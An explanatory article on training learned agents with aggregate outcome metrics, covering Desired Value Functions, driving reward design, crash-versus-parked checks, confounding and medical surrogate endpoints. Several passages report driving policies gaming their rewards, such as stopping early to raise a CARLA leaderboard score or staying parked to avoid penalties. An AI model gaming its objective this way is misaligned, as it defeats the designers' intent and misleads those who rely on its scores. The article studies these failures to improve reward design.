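# Aggregate outcome metrics as stand-ins for desired behaviour in learned agents

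## What is an aggregate outcome metric, and why train on one?

An aggregate outcome metric is a number that summarises what a whole interaction or group produced, such as the incident count for a stretch of traffic or the final score of a football match. Designers of learned agents use these metrics when they want an agent to have a lasting disposition, such as caution or cooperativeness, but cannot practically judge each of its actions. They score the result and treat the score as a sign of the disposition.

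An engineer who wants a careful self-driving car might train it on recordings of human traffic. Each recording shows several drivers over a few minutes, and nobody has labelled any of them as careful or reckless. If the car learns to copy every driver, it will learn from the reckless ones too. But each recording also has an incident count, which is zero for most and one or two for a few. The engineer could use these counts to tell the drivers apart, provided that careful driving goes with low counts and that somebody can work out which driver raised the count in a recording with incidents.

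### Terms

An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses what to do in it, such as a driver, a footballer or a piece of driving software. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) write a policy as a function π that takes the current state and time step and returns an action. Running a policy for a whole episode, such as one drive or one match, produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to the last step. When several agents act at once, the collective trajectory covers all of them.

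A training procedure adjusts the policy to raise or lower the value of an objective function. The designer may want something else. Here the designer wants a trait, caution, which is a lasting disposition to drive with care that no sensor records. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the designer optimises instead. In the recorded drives, the proxy is the incident count.

A score can apply to a single action, one agent's trajectory, a group or a population, and it is easy to switch between these without noticing.

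A score for a single action is what standard reinforcement learning assumes: the agent receives a reward after every action in every state. Football analysts have built something similar. Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2018), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, value each pass, shot or tackle by how much it changes the estimated chances of a goal at either end within the next ten actions:

V(a) = ΔP(scoring) − ΔP(conceding)

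A pass that raises the team's chance of scoring from 2% to 6% and its chance of conceding from 1% to 2% is worth +0.03 goals.

A trajectory score rates one agent's whole episode. In the setting that Efroni and colleagues study, the score is the sum of the rewards for all the steps, and the agent receives only that sum and the sequence of states and actions it went through. In general, the individual step rewards can't be recovered from the sum. Language model researchers call feedback given once per trajectory "outcome supervision" and feedback given at every step "process supervision".

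A group score is assigned to the group's collective trajectory. If two of the five cars in a scene collide, the scene has one incident. That count applies equally to the driver who ran the red light, the driver of the other car, and the three drivers who were nowhere near the collision.

A rate over a population divides a total count by exposure, the amount of opportunity for the event to occur. A fleet with 30 incidents in 10 million miles has a rate of 3 per million miles. A fleet with 10 incidents in 1 million miles has fewer incidents but a higher rate, 10 per million miles. Decroos and colleagues make the same correction for individual footballers, because more time on the pitch brings more chances to contribute. They add up a player's action values, multiply by 90 and divide by the minutes played. A player worth 4 goals over 1,800 minutes rates 0.2 per match, while a player worth 3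 goals over 900 minutes rates 0.3.

The term "aggregate outcome metric" covers group scores, rates, and trajectory scores based on the result of the episode, but not trajectory scores that add up judgements of every step.

### The Desired Value Function

Franzmeyer, Foerster and colleagues call an aggregate outcome metric for data with many interacting agents a Desired Value Function, or DVF. It takes a collective trajectory and returns one number for how desirable it was. In their leading example, the recorded drives, that number could be minus the incident count, so a scene without incidents scores 0 and a scene with two scores −2. They introduced the term in *Who to imitate*, a 2023 workshop paper that they developed into a 2024 conference paper, *Select to Perfect*. Their starting point is that developers commonly train AI agents on large datasets of human behaviour, some of which is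 unsafe or otherwise unwelcome.

A DVF scores whole scenes, not individual drivers. The method therefore estimates each driver's Exchange Value, which is the expected change in the collective score when that driver replaces a randomly chosen member of a group. It then trains a policy to copy only the drivers with high Exchange Values.

Two of their other examples recur in this literature. For social media threads, the score could record whether a thread turned hostile, and the aim would be to imitate people whose presence makes this less likely. In a football match, the final score is an easy measure of how the team did, but each player's contribution to it is hard to determine.

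The wording of the central assumption changed slightly as the work developed. In the abstract of *Who to imitate*, desired traits are "approximated" by a DVF. In the later abstract, Franzmeyer and colleagues write that desirability scores can "express" the desired characteristics of an agent. The earlier verb seems better, because an incident count depends on weather, traffic and other people's driving as well as on caution.

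According to the paper, a DVF does not describe desired behaviour completely, because it may cover only a part of it, such as the part that matters for safety. It is meant to supplement the imitation of people, which supplies the rest. In the recorded drives, an incident count reflects how a driver merges, how much room they leave a cyclist or how fast they take a bend in the rain only when these things lead to incidents. The car learns how to do them from the human drivers, and the count only helps to decide which drivers it learns from.

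The idea of rating a whole system's history is older than the DVF. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, surveyed large systems of learning agents with little or no central control, and assumed that each system has a "world utility function" that rates its possible histories. Their examples include air traffic control, message routing over a network and, more loosely, a national economy, for which an observer might declare the world utility to be average GDP over time. They stress that this function is not found within the economy and that someone defines it from outside, which is also true of a DVF. Wolpert and Tumer wanted to know what private reward to give each agent so that agents pursuing their own rewards would together raise the world utility and avoid a tragedy of the commons, where individual greed lowers the total. Franzmeyer and colleagues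 instead use the DVF to decide which people to copy from a record of past behaviour.

### Why score outcomes

The usual reason to train on an aggregate metric is that it takes less work than scoring each action. To train a car by standard reinforcement learning, someone or something has to score every action in every state the car passes through. Efroni and colleagues expect that a person given this job might refuse, because of its "Sisyphean nature", or might take too long to be of use. Even a willing annotator would have to weigh several criteria at once. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, mention safety, comfort and speed, and it is not obvious how to score a lane change that is smooth but slow. It is easier to call the whole drive good or bad, as Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) argue for self-driving cars and for robots in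 *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. As an intermediate option, Du and colleagues consider dividing a drive into segments, such as passing through an intersection, reversing or parking, and giving each a thumbs up or down.

A designer could avoid the annotator by writing a reward for every action by hand. Efroni and colleagues regard this as a heuristic that bypasses the problem. The designer must still decide in advance what each action is worth, which was the original difficulty.

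Asking users for feedback frequently can also distort it. Efroni and colleagues give the example of a software interface with several stages, whose designers would like users to rate every step. Users lose patience as the interruptions become more frequent, and their ratings may drop as a result. Asking one question at the end distorts the feedback much less.

Another reason is that individual contributions can be hard to see even for someone with unlimited time. Much of defending in football, for example, consists of standing in the right place to keep attacks from developing. Bischofberger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Blame is easier than praise*, cite the central defender Virgil van Dijk, who came second in the 2019 Ballon d'Or, the most prestigious individual prize in the men's game. Scoring defenders by their tackles, interceptions and blocks would have ranked him near the bottom,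 because he was in the 11th, 19th and 11th percentiles for those actions in the corresponding domestic season.

Analysts produce better scores for individuals than these, but the scores are very hard to check. Decroos and colleagues and Bischofberger and colleagues both say that no ground truth exists for what a player contributed. Bischofberger and colleagues divide the credit or blame for most passes among nearby defenders. They manually defined the zones that count as nearby, using a radius of 5 metres around the passer and, for dangerous passes, the receiver. They chose not to fit the zones to data because the available benchmarks were unreliable and a fitted model might reproduce their biases. The final score of the match requires no such choices, but it is much less informative because, as Decroos and colleagues point out, most actions do not change the scoreline directly.

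Conversations raise the same difficulty. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) prints the opening of an argument between two Wikipedia editors about whether a Belgian political crisis lasted eighteen months or four years. No comment in this opening is outright offensive. One editor keeps asking for sources, the other keeps giving dismissive answers, and the exchange ends in a personal attack. The paper concludes that derailment emerges from the conversation, and that a model that looks at comments one at a time will miss it. An annotator who scored each comment separately could easily miss it too.

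Finally, the outcome is often already on record, as football scores are. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil drew one of their two datasets from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Its moderators remove comments that break a rule against being rude or hostile. The researchers labelled each conversation by whether a moderator eventually removed a comment from it under this rule, which gave them 6,842 conversations without paying annotators. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) extended the collection period to 2022 and reached 19,578 conversations. Where no such record exists, researchers have to make one. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) starts from unlabelled group demonstrations of mixed quality and uses large language models, among other tools, to identify the expert ones before imitation begins.

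Free labels tend to be worse. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil warn that some of the Reddit conversations may contain toxic comments that moderators never flagged. Paid crowdworkers labelled their other dataset, 4,188 Wikipedia conversations, for personal attacks. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) compares the two kinds of label and finds the moderators' removals noisier. Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, was 0.34 with the removals and 1.88 with the annotated attacks. The two sites also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. However, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil added the Reddit data because they worried that the strict Wikipedia labels might not capture what moderators care about in practice.

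### From trait to trained policy

Training on an aggregate outcome metric relies on a chain:

trait → behaviour → outcome → recorded count → score → trained policy

Any of these links can fail. A cautious person who is late for a flight may drive recklessly, so the trait does not show in the behaviour. Careful behaviour can still end in a bad outcome, as when another car rear-ends a driver waiting at a red light. Some outcomes are never recorded, such as a scraped bumper that two drivers settle between themselves or a hostile comment that a moderator overlooks. An accurate record can still produce a misleading score if the engineer compares raw counts for drivers with very different mileages.

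Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, as a score does when a policy is trained on it. For example, a driving policy that kept the car in the garage would have a perfect incident record, and the incident count would not rank careful driving above it.

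## How is a record of outcomes turned into an objective function?

A record of driving is a list of events, such as two collisions, one red light run and 14 km covered. A training procedure needs a single number for each trajectory. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write that number as G(τ), where τ is the trajectory, and score a policy π by the average it would achieve:

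J(π) = E[G(τ)]

J is the objective function, so the designer has to encode everything they want in G. In reinforcement learning, G(τ) is the sum of the step rewards, and the rule that assigns them is called the reward function.

To write down G, the engineer must pick the events, decide how much worse some are than others, and choose an exposure to divide by. The engineer must then combine the results into one number and weigh incidents against the car's progress.

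### Choosing the events

Knox and colleagues list eight things that affect how good a drive was: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Passengers, regulators, manufacturers and pedestrians would each draw up the list differently.

An outcome that the designer leaves out has no effect on the score, so training does nothing to prevent it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars by self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. They used a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a real car. The map marked stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated every line as a yield sign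 and set no penalty for crossing one.

When the researchers tested the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, the cars often broke the rule at stop signs. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had mostly learned to give way, which helps to avoid collisions, but nothing in the reward made them stop at an empty junction.

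Designers also add terms that do not measure outcomes, such as small rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. This is called reward shaping, and it is meant to speed up learning by hinting at good behaviour. Knox and colleagues sum up the advice of two standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". One of the reward functions they reviewed penalises changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Shaping also requires designers to judge single steps again, which an aggregate outcome metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

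### Weighting severity

In a plain incident count, a scraped bumper counts the same as a death, so most designers weight incidents by severity. Sisask and colleagues set the penalty for hitting another vehicle at C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second. With C at 1, the penalty is 2 points at 10 m/s and a little over 1 at walking pace.

Other reward functions vary the collision penalty by victim. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the reward function deducts 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road, so driving onto an empty verge carries the same penalty as hitting a cyclist.

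The weights in a reward function can be far from any defensible value. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward function published with CARLA in 2017 gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points per unit of collision damage, which was measured from 0 to 1. The worst possible damage therefore cancelled out only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The main deterrent was that a collision also ended the drive, so the agent lost the points it could have gained afterwards.

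Weights are hard to justify partly because the attributes come in different units. Breaking the law, for example, can lead to a fine, hours lost in court or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything into money. Governments already do this for deaths with the "value of a statistical life", which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million, so an extra one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on a trip would cost $11.60. Using money would at least replace private guesses with figures that people outside the research team can dispute, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a driving policy on such an objective.

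### Dividing by exposure

Regulators usually divide the distance driven by the number of events. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the autonomous mode switched off or a safety driver took over. Others can calculate miles per collision from the collision reports the state collects. Reliability of the data aside, Knox and colleagues point out that each metric covers only two of their eight attributes, distance and one kind of bad event.

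The choice of denominator can change which problem looks bigger. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers on nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. They calculated failure rates in two ways. The first averages the percentage of cars that failed in each scene, so a single collision counts as 50% in a scene with two cars but only 10% in a scene with ten. The second divides the number of failed cars across all scenes by the total number of cars.

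On the training scenes, averaging over scenes gave a collision rate of 0.38% and an off-road rate of 0.26%, while the pooled rates were 0.26% for collisions and 0.35% for off-road driving. An engineer would therefore work on collisions first if using the scene average, but on keeping cars on the road if using the pooled rate.

Both denominators also included many cars that had little opportunity to fail, because they started right next to their goals and only had to stay there. Without these cars, the collision rate was 0.5% and the off-road rate was 0.6%.

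### Combining the results

The simplest rule is to add up all the outcomes, which lets many small successes make up for one disaster. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a single failure makes the whole result count as a failure. Cornelisse and colleagues count a scene as solved only if every car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. Across 10,000 test scenes, the average collision rate was 0.44% and 99.81% of cars reached their goals, but 896 of those same scenes, or about 9%, had at least one failure. The 9% figure is more useful to someone testing a self-driving car in these scenes, since one badly behaved car can spoil a test.

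A combining rule also contains a judgement about what matters, which is easier to see away from the road. Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024), in *Select to Perfect*, simulate groups that draw on a shared pool of resources. The pool starts at 200 units. At each step it grows by 25% and then loses whatever the members consume:

x(t+1) = max(1.25 × x(t) − total consumption at step t, 0)

A pool that reaches zero never recovers. Franzmeyer and colleagues score each group with three alternative Desired Value Functions: the final pool size, the total consumption, and the smallest amount any member consumed. The table shows these scores for three invented groups of three people over two steps.

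| Group | Final pool | Total consumption | Consumption of worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes anything | 312.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One member takes 250 units in the second step | 62.5 | 250 | 0 |
| Each member takes 10 units in each step | 245 | 60 | 20 |

Each group ranks first on one of the scores. The final pool rewards saving even if everyone goes without. Total consumption doesn't depend on who consumes, and the minimum depends only on the smallest share. A designer cannot determine which score to prefer from the record of who took what. A policy trained to copy the best group would learn to abstain, grab or share depending on which score the designer chose.

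The scores sometimes disagree less sharply. In the full simulation, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that taking more usually lowered an agent's Exchange Value, probably because growth compounds over 50 steps, so heavy early consumption leaves less for everyone later.

Suppose a new driving policy prevents ten collisions between cars but causes three more with cyclists. Its score would improve under an objective that adds up all collisions, since the total falls by seven, but might worsen under one based on the worst-off group of road users.

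### Setting incidents against progress

A car that never leaves the garage has no incidents, so designers add a reward for getting somewhere. The obvious measure is the share of the route completed. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers exactly halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both score 50% on average, but the researchers would prefer the second for their own commutes.

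Progress and incidents then need a common formula. The CARLA leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, calculates a driving score by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a coefficient for each infraction. *LangProp* (2024) lists the coefficients as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that completes its route scores 70 if it runs one red light and 49 if it runs two.

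Because penalties multiply, a car can score higher on a long route by stopping early. Suppose a car runs one red light per kilometre on a 10 km route. It scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8, if it finishes, but 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3, if it stops after 3 km. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that agents benefited from stopping early under version 2.0 of the leaderboard, where the best score was 6.8 out of 100. Version 2.1 changed the penalty formula to encourage cars to finish. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports a normalised score on very long routes for the same reason.

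Adding terms together has different problems. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes the score used by nuPlan, a simulator based on real-world driving data. Part of the score is an average of route completion, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2. A stationary car can get full marks for everything except route completion, and so earn 11/16 of the available weight. The official score guards against this by multiplying the average by several other terms, one of which depends on whether the car is making progress.

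Jaeger and colleagues also trained on a reward that added the four terms in these proportions. In nuPlan, this raised the score by about 2.5 points. Each nuPlan scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so the policy could not avoid driving. In early experiments in CARLA, additive terms made performance worse because policies got stuck not driving. Their main reward multiplies progress by penalties for speeding, discomfort and similar faults, so a car that makes no progress gets no reward.

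### The eight sanity checks of 2021

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and devised eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four means something is wrong with the function, while failing any of the last four is a warning that something may be.

| Check | Problem to look for | What they found, or their example |
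|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for how the car drives, with no assurance that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference orderings | A trajectory that people agree is worse gets the higher score | 7 of 9 functions scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference points | The function tolerates more risk than people would | All 9 did |
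| 4. Learnable loopholes | Trained policies raise the score by behaving badly | No blatant cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track when it should not have |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters is not in the score | Ignoring passengers can produce jerky driving |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The score counts one outcome twice | A collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for damage to the car |
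| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks right | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem, such as when a drive ends | 9 of 10 publications |

In the seventh check, Knox and colleagues object to adjusting a reward until it works, because the designer is then changing the definition of success to suit one learning algorithm. The resulting weights may work only with that algorithm, those test roads and that length of trial run. The check may seem unfair, since such adjustment is normal engineering, but they accept it when the observed behaviour has taught the designer something new about good driving, or when the designer is tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the true one.

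### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car to a certain crash. Nine of the ten publications gave enough information to calculate both scores, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

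The third check asks how often a car may crash before the score for driving falls below the score for staying parked. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds, with every other trip ending in a crash. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and parking have the same average score:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Take a simple reward of 1 point per kilometre, with a deduction of C points for a crash. On a trip of L km, staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores L, and a crash halfway scores L/2 − C. The equation becomes:

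pL + (1 − p)(L/2 − C) = 0

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = C/L − 1/2, which is the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point. Each successful trip covers L km and the crashed trip adds another L/2 km, so the distance per crash is:

(C/L − 1/2) × L + L/2 = C

Driving therefore scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes exactly once every C km, however long the trip is. With a 10 km trip and a penalty of 100 points, the scores are equal when the car completes an average of 9.5 trips per crash, covering 95 km on those trips and another 5 km before the crash. If C is less than half the trip length, driving scores higher than staying parked even when a crash is certain.

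If a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash penalty of 100 points is far too small to make driving worthwhile only for a car at least as safe as American drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate for those drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, which would require a penalty of 800,000 points.

The published reward functions were far from this. One of the two that passed the crash test was for crossing junctions. Knox and colleagues report that it gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1. If a crossing takes five seconds, a success scores 0.75 and a crash halfway scores −10.125. Driving then has the same average score as waiting if the car makes about five successful crossings per crash.

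For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues multiplied the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that. Even under the strictest, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would score as well as one that stayed parked. The human figure is rough, but a factor of 2,000 allows for a large error. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

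### Testing a 2025 reward

Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated drivers earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 each time they left the road. A collision did not end the episode, so a car could carry on after one.

| What the car does | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with no incidents | 1 |
| Reaches the goal after one collision | 0.25 |
| Stays where it is | 0 |
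| Reaches the goal after two collisions | −0.5 |
| Collides once and never reaches the goal | −0.75 |

This reward passes the original version of the crash test, since a car that crashes and stops scores below an idle one. However, a car that reaches the goal after one collision still scores above an idle one. A car scores the same as an idle one when it has four collisions for every three goals reached.

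Cornelisse and colleagues present their approach as a way to tune agents to a chosen collision rate. Nobody would want this from a real car, but the researchers designed the reward for simulated traffic, where the agents play the other road users while engineers test self-driving systems. Some of those tests need drivers who reliably cause near-collisions.

The lenient penalty also did less harm than the break-even point suggests. The trained agents collided in well under 1% of cases, because a clean run scores 1 and a run with a collision scores at most 0.25, so an agent that can reach the goal cleanly is better off doing so. The break-even point matters more when safety and progress conflict, as on an icy road where the safest choice is not to set out. Despite the low collision rate, the agents crashed about once every 30 minutes, which the researchers acknowledge is far worse than human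 driving.

### Would a heavy penalty teach the car not to move?

Reinforcement learning starts with a policy that drives more or less at random. If each crash deducts 800,000 points, the policy will quickly learn to stand still because that scores best, and it may never collect enough experience to improve. On this view, the penalties have to be lenient for training to work in practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that standing still would be the correct behaviour for the policy, because it is not yet safe enough to drive. They think the training method should get it past this stage. The designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small collision penalty that is raised to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is then openly a temporary aid, and the final policy trains on the real objective.

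They also point out that a fixed penalty that discourages collisions without stopping a beginner from driving will be too weak once the policy is competent. The definition of good driving should not depend on how well the learner currently drives.

Later work confirms the difficulty. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that an agent behaving randomly hits a road edge much more often than it reaches its goal. Most of its feedback is negative, so it learns to avoid actions such as accelerating and may freeze. They suggest making the agent explore more so that it succeeds often enough early on. Another option is to remove a car from the scene when it collides, without a penalty, so that it loses only its chance to reach the goal.

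Jaeger and colleagues, who cite the 2021 paper, chose something close to this second option. Completing a route in CARLA is worth 100 points, and a collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point. They kept the penalty small so that the policy would not lose points early in training for starting to drive. A car that crashes halfway through every route therefore scores 49 each time, while a parked car scores 0, so the reward clearly fails the test of Knox and colleagues.

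They defend their reward by arguing that it has the same best possible policy as the benchmark's own score, which is to complete the route without an infraction. That is a good argument if training gets close to that policy, but their final policy was still some way off, completing 82% of its routes on average. For an imperfect policy, how the reward ranks different failures matters, and this reward ranks a crash far above staying put. The approach of Knox and colleagues seems better for a car that will drive on real roads, although neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Cornelisse and colleagues tried raising the penalty to a human level as training went on.

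### Reward design since 2021

Jaeger and colleagues compared their simple reward, which contains few hints about how to drive, with an older shaped reward that adds up rewards for speed, position and heading. The shaped reward worked better with small batches of training data, with a CARLA driving score of 34 against 21. With batches four times as large, its score fell to 2 as the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, while the simple reward's score rose to 38. With 300 million samples and still larger batches, the simple reward reached 64. These results weaken the usual argument for shaping, which is that policies cannot learn without it.

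Shaping is still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for keeping a time gap, penalties for jerky steering and a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A car could collect that bonus indefinitely by staying parked.

Collision penalties also remain low in some recent work. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), reaching the destination adds 100 points and a collision subtracts 50. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, an agent that crashes twice per arrival scores the same as one that stays parked. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* rewards arrival with 25 points and penalises a vehicle collision by 10, so the break-even rate by the same calculation is two and a half crashes per arrival.

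Some penalties are much larger. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as a typical value. The effect of such a penalty depends on the rewards available to the car. At 1 point per kilometre, a car that crashed every 3,000 km would still break even. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, whatever progress the car made. A stationary car makes no progress and scores about 0, so a crash scores worse than idling.

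Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most practitioners still design rewards by trial and error, adjusting a reward, training an agent and looking at what it does. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes trying a reward that made the agent stop too early. Lower thresholds let the agent avoid the penalty altogether and learn to break the rules.

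Their alternative turns the second sanity check into a number. An expert looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better in each. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient then measures how often the reward function ranks the pairs in the same way. If P is the number of agreements and Q the number of disagreements, and there are no ties, the coefficient is:

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

A reward function that matches the expert on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. The designer can calculate this score immediately after changing a weight, without training an agent.

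Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Six of them saw the coefficient as they worked and five did not. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were so few participants, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The work was still laborious, as participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

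A reward function with a good coefficient can still imply an unacceptable attitude to risk. With 1 point per kilometre and a 10 km trip, crash penalties of 100 and 800,000 points both rank a successful trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash. An expert who compares only single drives could not distinguish the two penalties. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, defines it for preferences between distributions of trajectories, so an expert could compare staying parked with, for example, a policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips. That comparison would also test the indifference point.

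## What must hold for an outcome to stand in for a trait?

With sensible events, weights and a denominator, an engineer has a good measure of incidents. But the engineer wants caution, and *Who to imitate* assumes that a score on collective outcomes can approximate such a trait. For recorded drives, that assumption includes at least six narrower assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | In *Select to Perfect* |
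|---|---|---|
| The trait affects the outcome | Black ice and faulty signals cause most of the incidents | Stated |
| Exposure is comparable | One person drives on motorways and another past schools | Implicit |
| Recording is even | Some drivers report their scrapes and others hide them | Implicit |
| Agents behave alike across episodes | Someone drives carefully with children in the car and recklessly alone | Stated |
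| Who meets whom is unrelated to the trait | Careful drivers mostly share the road with careless ones | Implicit |
| The relation survives training | A policy learns to avoid incidents by not driving | Implicit |

Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume individuals behave similarly across trajectories, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work. Their method depends on the assumption because it gives each driver a single Exchange Value and then copies everything that driver did. A parent who drives carefully with children in the car but recklessly when alone would get a middling value, and the policy would learn either both habits or neither.

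Dividing by distance alone does not make exposure comparable, because a car has fewer chances to hit someone on a kilometre of empty motorway than on a kilometre of shopping street. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for self-driving cars and treats exposure as part of what an evaluation sets out to measure, not as a correction to apply afterwards.

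Missing records do little harm to a comparison if each group is missing the same share. Suppose that over the same distance careful drivers have 10 incidents and careless drivers have 20. If half of each group's incidents go unrecorded, the counts are 5 and 10, and the careful drivers still have fewer. But if careful drivers report 90% of their incidents and careless drivers report 40%, the counts are 9 and 8, and the careful drivers wrongly appear worse.

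The assumption about who meets whom matters because everyone in a scene gets the same score. If every recorded scene contains one careful and one careless driver, careful and careless drivers will have identical records, however much data the engineer collects. On a discussion forum, someone who joins heated threads to calm people down will appear in more hostile threads than someone who avoids arguments. By definition, the Exchange Value compares agents in randomly composed groups, but groups in traffic and conversation do not form at random.

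### A careful driver with a bad record

Suppose a taxi company sends its most careful drivers to the busy city centre and keeps the others on quiet roads. The table gives incidents per 1,000 trips.

| Drivers | Quiet roads | City centre | Share of trips in the centre | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 10 | 90% | 9.1 |
| Careless | 2 | 20 | 10% | 3.8 |

The careful drivers' overall rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, and the careless drivers' is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. Careful drivers have half the incident rate of careless drivers on each kind of road but more than twice the rate overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The type of road is a confounder, a third factor linked to both the trait and the outcome.

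If the engineer picks the drivers with the lowest overall rates, the car will learn from the careless ones. If 90% of its trips were then in the centre, it would have 18.2 incidents per 1,000 trips, twice as many as the careful drivers the engineer passed over.

The company could also get the wrong answer with a less lopsided rota. If careless drivers make 10% of their trips in the centre, careful drivers look worse once they make more than about 31% of theirs there. Collecting more trips won't help, because the measured rates will only get closer to 9.1 and 3.8. Dividing by the number of trips won't help either, because these rates are already per trip.

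Comparing drivers on the same kind of road does help, as does calculating what each group's rate would be with the same mix of trips. If half the trips were in the centre, the rates would be 5.5 for careful drivers and 11 for careless ones. The recordings must show the type of road, and both groups must have driven on both types. The comparison also takes a lot of data. A careful driver with 1,000 trips has made only 100 of them on quiet roads, with an expected 0.1 incidents, and the engineer cannot pool the careful drivers without already knowing who they are.

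### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that they hope will predict the outcome patients care about. According to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a valid surrogate must correlate strongly with that outcome and capture the treatment's full net effect on it.

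In both medicine and driving, somebody intervenes, improves the measured quantity and wants to know whether the thing that matters has improved too. The engineer's intervention is training. The comparison is not exact, because a tumour grows before it kills, while an incident happens after careless driving.

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for surrogates. The central one requires the treatment and the true outcome to be independent among patients with the same surrogate value. Researchers can test this with a regression:

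T = a + bZ + cS

T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate, and Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. If S captures the whole effect of the treatment, b should be zero, because Z adds no information about T once S is in the equation.

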